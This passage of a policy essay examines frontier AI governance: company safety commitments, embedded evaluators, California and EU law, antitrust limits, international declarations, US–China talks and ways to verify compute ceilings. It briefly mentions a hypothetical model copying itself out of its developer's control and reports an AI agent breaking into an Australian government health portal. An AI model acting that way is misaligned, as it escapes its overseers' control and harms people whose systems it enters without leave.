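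Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a more conventional private standard, in December 2023. An auditor checks that a company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the effects of its AI systems and reviews its own work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. Like the Responsible Care codes, the standard covers how a company manages risk but lets the company decide how much risk to accept. The certificate is useful to a bank choosing a supplier, but it cannot show whether a particular model is safe to release.

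The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI counterpart to the nuclear institute, but a distant one, because it doesn't send inspectors or grade its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance on safety testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them.

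### Do the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into a detailed scoring guide and graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports scores from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple, which signed a year after the first group. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on the promise to protect model weights.

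A zero in this study means a company disclosed nothing relevant, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to say little about it. The low scores are therefore better evidence of secrecy than of broken promises. But secrecy is a serious fault in a system that depends on public pressure. Wang and colleagues also found many promises too vaguely worded to determine what would fulfil them, and noted that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public.

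Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, just as nobody had in the dispute over American drone sales under the Missile Technology Control Regime.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of companies' promises by comparing twelve frameworks with 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. One that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. Few frameworks specified when the company would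 stop developing a model. A company could keep every promise in such a framework and still take risks that a nuclear operator could not.

### Auditors and resident evaluators

The newest company commitments address the lack of checking. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

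Companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is awkward. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break no law, though it would embarrass itself and annoy the president. Avoiding the president's displeasure may be a stronger incentive than it sounds for companies that want federal contracts and permits for data centres, but that depends on how much this president, and the next one, cares about the accord.

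Two companies have given outsiders access for longer periods. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access much like that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

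OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such delays matter because the industry releases new models every few months, and a report published after a release comes too late to help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is wise.

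The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. An examiner has a legal right to be in the bank and works for an agency that can fine it, while METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. But METR can tell the public what it finds, whereas bank examiners have to keep most of their findings secret.

The nuclear institute's experience suggests that publication can make inspection reports less candid. The institute at first sent its reports to the whole industry, and its inspectors avoided blunt language because chief executives worried about who might read them. It then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its president at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 said that discussions had become more candid. Secrecy was tolerable there because the NRC carried out its own inspections and the institute had to make sure that the NRC learned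 of violations. AI evaluators mostly have no such regulator, so the right to publish matters more for them than perfect candour.

### Where promises have become duties

California has gone furthest in giving company promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers or mislead the public about their compliance. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, but each company still chooses its own thresholds, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The act's $1 million penalty is also small for a business that spends billions on computing.

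The European Union has set AI developers' duties by law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted after consulting the industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the duties still apply to it. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to impose fines for violations.

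Both laws rely on practices that companies developed voluntarily, such as testing for dangerous abilities and publishing thresholds. The companies' commitments therefore supplied some of the content of the laws, as the American Law Institute's work did for product liability. But the commitments were a poor substitute for law, because a company could abandon them whenever they became expensive.

### The antitrust objection

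Competition law is an obstacle to any arrangement in which rivals police each other. King and Lenox gave it as one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members, and Ball warns that AI companies may break the law merely by sharing certain safety information directly.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

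The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one, and American law allows competitors to jointly ask the government to regulate them. A private pact to delay new models would be much riskier, even if everyone involved wanted to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

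Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors for good reason. If all the leading companies delay their next model, they save money and face less competition while their customers wait, which is also what a cartel would want. Courts are badly placed to distinguish a safety pause from a cartel. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to warn each other about a security flaw, but it would help less with an agreement to stop training, which directly limits competition. A government can order such a pause by law, in which case the companies need no agreement with each other.

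### Private certifiers or a public registry?

Ball accepts that voluntary promises are too weak but thinks a single government regulator would be slow, inexpert and exposed to politics. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers and audit them every year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. A developer that passed would be immune from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

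The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip every company it certified of immunity. If immunity is worth 100 to a company and a lax certifier would save it 5, the company should avoid that certifier when it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that the commission will revoke its licence. But if most of the leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might look for a reason not to do it.

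Ball's bargain also replaces pressure from lawsuits with pressure from audits. He argues that lawsuits are a bad way to govern AI, because juries lack expertise and about half the money goes to lawyers and other costs. He adds that nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster uses the telephone. But a telephone company has little chance of spotting the fraud, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can often monitor how people use it. The case for immunity is therefore weaker for AI developers than for telephone companies, and it depends on audits good enough to replace lawsuits.

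Mengesha's objection to current safety policies would apply to Ball's certifiers too. Each policy covers one company's efforts to prevent harm, and hardly any say what several companies should do together when prevention fails. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. The developer, its rivals, the cloud companies whose computers the model might be using and the government would all have to act quickly without knowing one another's plans.

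A company has little incentive to keep staff and computers ready for an emergency on its own, because it bears the cost while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites laboratory games in which players could avert a disaster if they contributed enough money between them. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much would be enough.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry with a library of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse them.

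Ball and Mengesha disagree less than they seem to, since both want a public body behind the private ones, and a country could have both competing certifiers and a registry. The tension between them is over competition. Ball wants certifiers to experiment with different methods, which makes sense for finding better safety tests. But in an emergency, a shared procedure can be more useful than a slightly better one that only half the companies follow, because the companies' responses need to be compatible.

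Mengesha thinks that openness about plans, without any legal obligation, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. This is plausible for questions such as whom to call and what to name an incident, where nobody gains by departing from the plan, but less so when the plan would require a company to switch off its most profitable model. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Someone would then have to rule on whether the trigger had been met, over the objections of a company with a lot of money at stake.

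## Is there already an international regime for frontier AI safety?

Since 2023, governments have made promises about AI to one another and obtained promises from companies. They have signed declarations, linked their testing institutes and, in July 2026, founded an international organisation. But no treaty limits how powerful a model a country or company may train, or sets out what must happen before its release.

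The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. An agreement that one of them did not join could still be a regime, but it would leave out a large share of those models.

### What governments have signed

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that general-purpose AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the phrase as an example of how governments present AI's dangers alongside its promise.

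In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out shared thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe. China took part but did not sign. No shared thresholds followed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit that heavy regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and neglected national security.

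The United States and China both signed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026, along with more than eighty others, but it was voluntary and mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. The later summit statements attracted more signatures than the earlier ones but dealt less with catastrophic risk.

A smaller group returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call, whose text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its first backers were nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promised to keep the means to shut down their models, even during training. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron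 counted 18 heads of state and government among the signatories.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions, though. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

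The governments' testing institutes do more technical work. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States but not China. This is close to coordination in Stein's sense, since every institute gains from comparable methods and none gains by measuring differently. Agreement on methods doesn't settle what a government should do about a worrying result.

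### What the United States and China agreed

In September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), although their officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in 2024.

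Later that week, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

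Each government described the channel in a single sentence and did not specify what counts as an incident or how soon to report one. Such a channel needs no organisation, but it works only if the government being contacted responds. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that picks its own targets might be allowed under the narrower version but not the broader one.

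Trump said the two sides agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

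Collaboration, in Stein's sense, begins with a definition of cheating, and the public accounts do not contain one, though two governments can have an understanding without publishing it. The understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 was clearer, because both governments stated publicly that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The United Nations

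The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026, over US objections. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules. In a brief released on 22 November, it pointed out that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, and recommended that countries test systems in their own languages.

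The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared international rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans making such weapons by any method, so the AI ban would mostly restate existing law. Verification would be new, and governments have failed to add it to that convention since the 1990s.

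Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, calling on governments to begin discussing a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He wanted it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. Only member states can open negotiations, and Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

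### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. The 37 members include Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. The United States, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU countries have not joined.

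WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions any power to inspect a model, limit its training or penalise a member.

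For frontier safety, the Council in Shanghai is an organisation without a regime, and a better example of one than Stein's own, the United Nations. Even if the Council adopted strict safety rules, China would still be the only member whose companies compete near the frontier. Many other members have different worries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a criticism of American limits on chip exports.

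The members could still gain influence as customers. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. AI companies would find it hard to ignore thirty-seven countries making such demands together. But China leads the organisation and its companies are among the main sellers, so it has reason to resist conditions they would find expensive.

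The main arrangements divide up as follows.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Keep studying and discussing the risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Work towards shared risk thresholds |
| Testing network, 2024 | Yes | No | Make test methods comparable |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
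| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Spread the benefits of AI |
| Shanghai organisation, 2026 | No | Yes | Help developing countries build and use AI |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Exchange views and report incidents |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | Evaluate models and share incident reports |

### Krasner's four parts

Governments have come closer to agreeing on principles, or shared beliefs, than on the other three elements in Krasner's definition. Most now accept that frontier models could do serious harm across borders. Xi said in Washington that AI must stay "under human control", repeating almost exactly what speakers had told the Security Council the day before.

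But the agreement is shallow. In the same month, Trump called fears that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Natorski finds that governments' joint texts on AI repeatedly describe it as opening a new era, as inevitable, and as bringing both opportunities and risks. Governments that share these ideas could still adopt almost any policy on frontier models.

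Norms are harder to find. The best candidates are that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release and that those who learn of a serious incident should warn the people affected. Levy and colleagues counted complaints that appeal to the rules as one sign of a working regime. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and Australia learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The anger suggests that people expect a warning. But governments had not agreed on how quickly a company, or its home government, should give one, and Australia began planning its own crackdown.

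Governments have agreed on almost no specific rules. More than two years after the ministers in Seoul set out to agree on thresholds, the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to establish a common framework. They committed in general terms to sharing information about incidents and setting up early warning systems. But they did not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and they left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

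Decision-making procedures exist, but in separate places. The Shanghai organisation has its Council, the UN General Assembly votes, and each summit's host negotiates a text. No forum regularly brings the United States, China and other governments together to make decisions about frontier models.

Krasner also required expectations to converge, so each government in a frontier AI regime would plan on the others showing restraint. The United States does not appear to be doing so. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

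No organisation governs the AI safety declarations, and few of them have become norms. The taboo against using nuclear weapons was unwritten at first, yet Eisenhower and Dulles complained about it in private because it limited what they could do. There is little sign so far that the Bletchley declaration has constrained any leader in this way.

### Has any state given up a choice?

Under Stein's test, a regime exists only if a joint decision changes behaviour. For frontier AI, one can ask whether any state has refrained from doing something it otherwise would have done.

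In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising young AI company to protect. But the following year all three accepted the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on the developers of such models, and none of them can now exempt its own companies. This arrangement is a regime by Stein's test, though it has a formal organisation behind it. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, but it does not commit the American or Chinese government to anything.

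In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict exports to China of machines for making advanced chips, which cost the Dutch manufacturer ASML sales. The Dutch government would probably have permitted more of those sales without American pressure. The three governments had no treaty or secretariat and did not publish the terms, yet their export policies changed. This is good evidence that an informal agreement can affect frontier AI. But the agreement was meant to hold back a rival, and it did nothing to make anyone's models safer. The American limits on selling AI chips are a simpler case, because the United States sets them alone.

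The United States and China have conceded very little to each other. The American military already had a policy requiring human judgement over the use of force, so the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, required little change from the United States. The incident channel would pass Stein's test if either government used it to report something embarrassing that it could have hidden.

The summits probably encouraged governments to found testing institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and several other countries followed within a year. Founding an institute takes money and staff, but it does not limit a government's freedom to let its companies release whatever they build.

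### What would absence look like?

Scholars of regimes have mostly studied cases in which states succeeded in creating one. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, argued that this left the field without a control group. Even if scientists had campaigned for every successful environmental treaty, this would not show that their campaigns produce treaties, because scientists have also campaigned in areas where no treaty followed. Predicting an AI regime by analogy with nuclear inspections or the ozone layer calls for the same caution, since both are cases in which states succeeded.

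Dimitrov and colleagues defined a nonregime as a policy area in which states have no multilateral agreement to coordinate their actions. In practice they looked for binding treaties, a stricter requirement than Krasner's or Stein's. They also required that at least three countries have their own policies on the subject, because otherwise nobody would expect an international one. Frontier AI meets that condition, since the EU, China and South Korea all have laws or regulations that cover powerful models.

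A nonregime needs explaining only if states could gain from an agreement. If the United States and China cared only about getting ahead of each other, the absence of a regime would not need explaining. Their decision to set up an incident channel suggests that they see some dangers to both countries.

Dimitrov and colleagues divided the making of a regime into three stages: no serious effort, systematic efforts such as negotiations, and a treaty. A policy area can stay at the first stage (Type A), get stuck at the second (Type B), or reach the second and fall back to the first when states give up (Type C). Coral reefs were Type A because governments had never negotiated about them. Forests were Type B because governments had discussed a binding convention since 1990 but by 2007 had produced only non-binding initiatives.

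Frontier AI safety does not fit neatly into any of these. It looks like Type B because governments have discussed it constantly since 2023, but nobody is yet negotiating a treaty on frontier models. Guterres asked governments to *begin* discussions, and a suggestion by one party does not count as a serious effort. Strictly, frontier AI is still at the first stage, despite four summits and many signatures. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states leave out activities that protect their national security.

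Competition policy may be the closest parallel. The European Union wanted binding international rules, while the United States preferred looser cooperation and did not want to give up its own approach. Neither prevailed, and national competition authorities formed a network that published non-binding recommended practices for reviewing mergers. Dimitrov and colleagues thought it the most successful cooperation in the field. The AI testing network could easily end up in the same position, with useful shared methods but no agreement on when to hold a model back.

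### Emerging, partial or missing?

Macron and the other signatories of the Paris Call treat a regime as already under construction. They claimed consensus on the need for predictable regulation, quick results on incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation. The ozone convention of 1985 is a precedent for their optimism. It contained few firm obligations, but two years later governments agreed to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The US–China channel also came within days of Trump's speech against global control, so his public statements do not reliably predict what his officials will negotiate. The long talks about forests, however, did not lead to binding limits, and in the early years an observer might have found it hard to tell whether the ozone or the forest talks would do so.

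Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), saw a promising foundation in several regimes that together formed a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. They thought strengthening these was more realistic than building something new. Natorski's survey similarly found many frameworks, nearly all producing non-binding commitments, with states keeping control of the decisions.

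Guterres described protections against AI risks as fragmented and asked for a "common foundation", which comes close to denying that a regime exists. An advisory body he appointed had concluded in 2024 that there was no comprehensive global framework. Trump agrees that there is none and wants to keep it that way, writing before he met Xi in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

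Roberts and colleagues give the best description of AI governance as a whole, in which the EU's rules, the testing network and the chip-equipment agreement each cover a part. Frontier safety is narrower. If it means restraint by the countries whose companies build the most dangerous models, there was no regime in early December 2026, because neither the United States nor China had publicly agreed, for the other's sake, to limit the training or release of a model.

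That could change quickly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026)). Another declaration from either meeting would be weak evidence of a regime. A Chinese or American decision to delay a model because of an agreement between the two governments, even an unwritten one, would be much stronger evidence.

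## Which frontier AI safety tasks would need a formal organisation?

States have created hundreds of formal organisations, although they can often cooperate without one. In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) explained this by two properties that rules alone lack, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that a permanent staff does a job once, instead of every member doing it separately, and is already in place when an emergency comes. Independence means that the body has some autonomy, so states may accept a finding or an inspection from it that they would refuse from a rival. For example, a government in financial trouble can more easily tell voters that it is meeting the IMF's conditions than that it is obeying the United States.

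On this account, an AI safety task needs a formal body only if governments cannot sensibly do the work separately or would not believe one another's results.

| Task | Which of Stein's dilemmas? | Least arrangement that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods and terms | Common aversions | A convention among testing institutes |
| Warning of incidents | Mostly common interests | National reporting laws and a hotline with agreed definitions |
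| Security of model weights | Neither, as far as keeping criminals out goes | National law |
| Limits on training or its pace | Common interests | An agreement that each government enforces at home |
| Checking those limits | Common interests | Mutual inspection between two countries, an inspectorate for many |

### Test methods and terms

Suppose two institutes test whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts at each problem. One institute allows one attempt per problem and reports 20 per cent. The other allows ten and counts a problem as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it reports 89 per cent. Both scores are accurate, but two governments that read them might think the institutes had tested different models.

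A convention is enough to avoid this confusion, and the existing network of testing institutes is already working on one. A government that wants to protect a national AI company may prefer a lenient method, but others can see which method it has chosen. Someone has to retire tests once their answers appear in models' training data, but the institutes could take turns doing this.

China is outside the network. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety research rivals could share without helping each other build stronger models, exposing secrets or letting each other plant hidden flaws. It finds that shared protocols and verification methods are the most suitable subjects. Tests for biological or nuclear abilities are riskier to share, because they can reveal what a government knows about weapons.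 Rivals could agree on how to score such tests while each keeps its own questions secret.

### Warning of incidents

Each government would like to hear about everyone else's incidents and keep quiet about its own. A report can embarrass a company, invite lawsuits and show rivals what the company's models can do. A hotline doesn't remove the temptation to stay quiet. Some incidents are easier to report, though. If a model were copying itself from one country's computers to another's, the government where it started would probably want help.

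When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted it only after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. An AI incident leaves no radiation for other countries to detect. Even the government of the country where it happens may not know about it unless the developer has a legal duty to report it, so national reporting laws have to come before any international channel.

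Two governments can run a channel for reporting incidents with only an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline and a contact on each side. A central office becomes useful as the group grows, because twenty governments would need 190 lines to connect every pair but only twenty to connect each government to the office. A few clerical staff could pass on messages, but deciding whether a government had concealed an incident would take an independent body with access to evidence.

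### Guarding the weights

A company has good reason to protect its model weights, since a thief gets the whole product. But the company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a theft would cost the company $10 million and everyone else $90 million, the company has no commercial reason to spend more than $10 million on preventing it. A government can correct this by setting a security standard in law.

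The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company had yet reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fifth is meant to keep out the most capable states, and Belfield thought companies might need help from their countries' intelligence agencies to reach it.

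Governments share an interest in keeping model weights away from criminals, but the United States and China may each also want to steal the other's. A promise not to spy would be almost impossible to check, but they could still help each other guard against third parties. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised firing of a nuclear weapon. It could share these designs without revealing anything about the weapons themselves, and governments should be able to share much computer security advice without revealing anything about their models. This kind of help does not require an international body. Foreign inspectors could even make the weights less secure, because any visitor to a data centre might try to steal them.

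### Limiting what developers may train

Limits on training are the clearest case for collaboration in Stein's sense. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance's answer to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might continue while the United States paused. Chinese officials have the same reason to doubt the United States.

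Some limits on AI development are harder to check than others. A ceiling on computing power limits how many calculations, or FLOP, a developer may use to train a model. Large training runs need large data centres, which outsiders can often find. A limit on pace might instead make a developer wait before using a new model to help build the next one. A data centre looks the same from the outside whether or not the developer is obeying that rule, so checking would require access to its staff and records. A ban on certain lines of research is harder still to check, because a few people can develop an idea with modest equipment.

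Each government could impose any of these limits on its own companies without an international body, but it would hesitate to keep them in place for long unless it could see its rival doing the same.

### Finding the chips

Researchers have studied a ceiling on computing power more than any other limit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide checking it into three parts: tracking new chips from the factory, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that declared chips do nothing forbidden.

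New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms make the memory they need. Even without China's agreement, the governments that host these companies could record where each chip goes, although they would know less about chips made in China.

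Finding undeclared chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

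A state can use satellites to look for data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A data centre a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundred chips fits into a shipping container.

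Aircraft can see more detail, but they need access to the other country's airspace. Electricity records would help with larger sites, but only if the local utility provides them. For small sites, governments would have to rely mostly on informants and intelligence. If the other country is hiding its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

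Whether a hidden site matters depends on how high the ceiling is. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible ceilings, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 41 weeks | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
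| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 41 weeks |

All three ceilings appear in proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. A site too small for satellites to recognise would take years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷, but could exceed one of 10²⁵ in about a month. A strict ceiling is therefore much harder to check than a loose one, but a loose one permits more dangerous models.

The ceiling would also have to fall over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations. New techniques for training across several sites make cheating harder to detect, since a developer could divide the work among buildings that each look ordinary. The estimate of what satellites can see comes from one open study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government deciding whether to restrain itself would want evidence that its satellites can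 detect cheating.

### Checking what the chips do

Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer users' questions, so finding a data centre does not reveal whether anyone is breaking the rules inside it. Checking for violations requires some cooperation from the data centre's owner.

Inspectors could visit, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the flow of power and data. They could also ask a developer to keep records of a training run, then repeat randomly chosen pieces themselves and check whether the results match. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the pieces, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one false piece about 95 per cent of the time. An honest developer would have to reveal only a small part of its work, though that part might be a trade secret.

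*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says governments could begin on-site inspections now, but notes that these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts. If there were 1,000, a team that visited 200 a year would take five years to reach them all. An assessment cited in the paper found that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with hardware checks and constant monitoring for deception, were not yet feasible.

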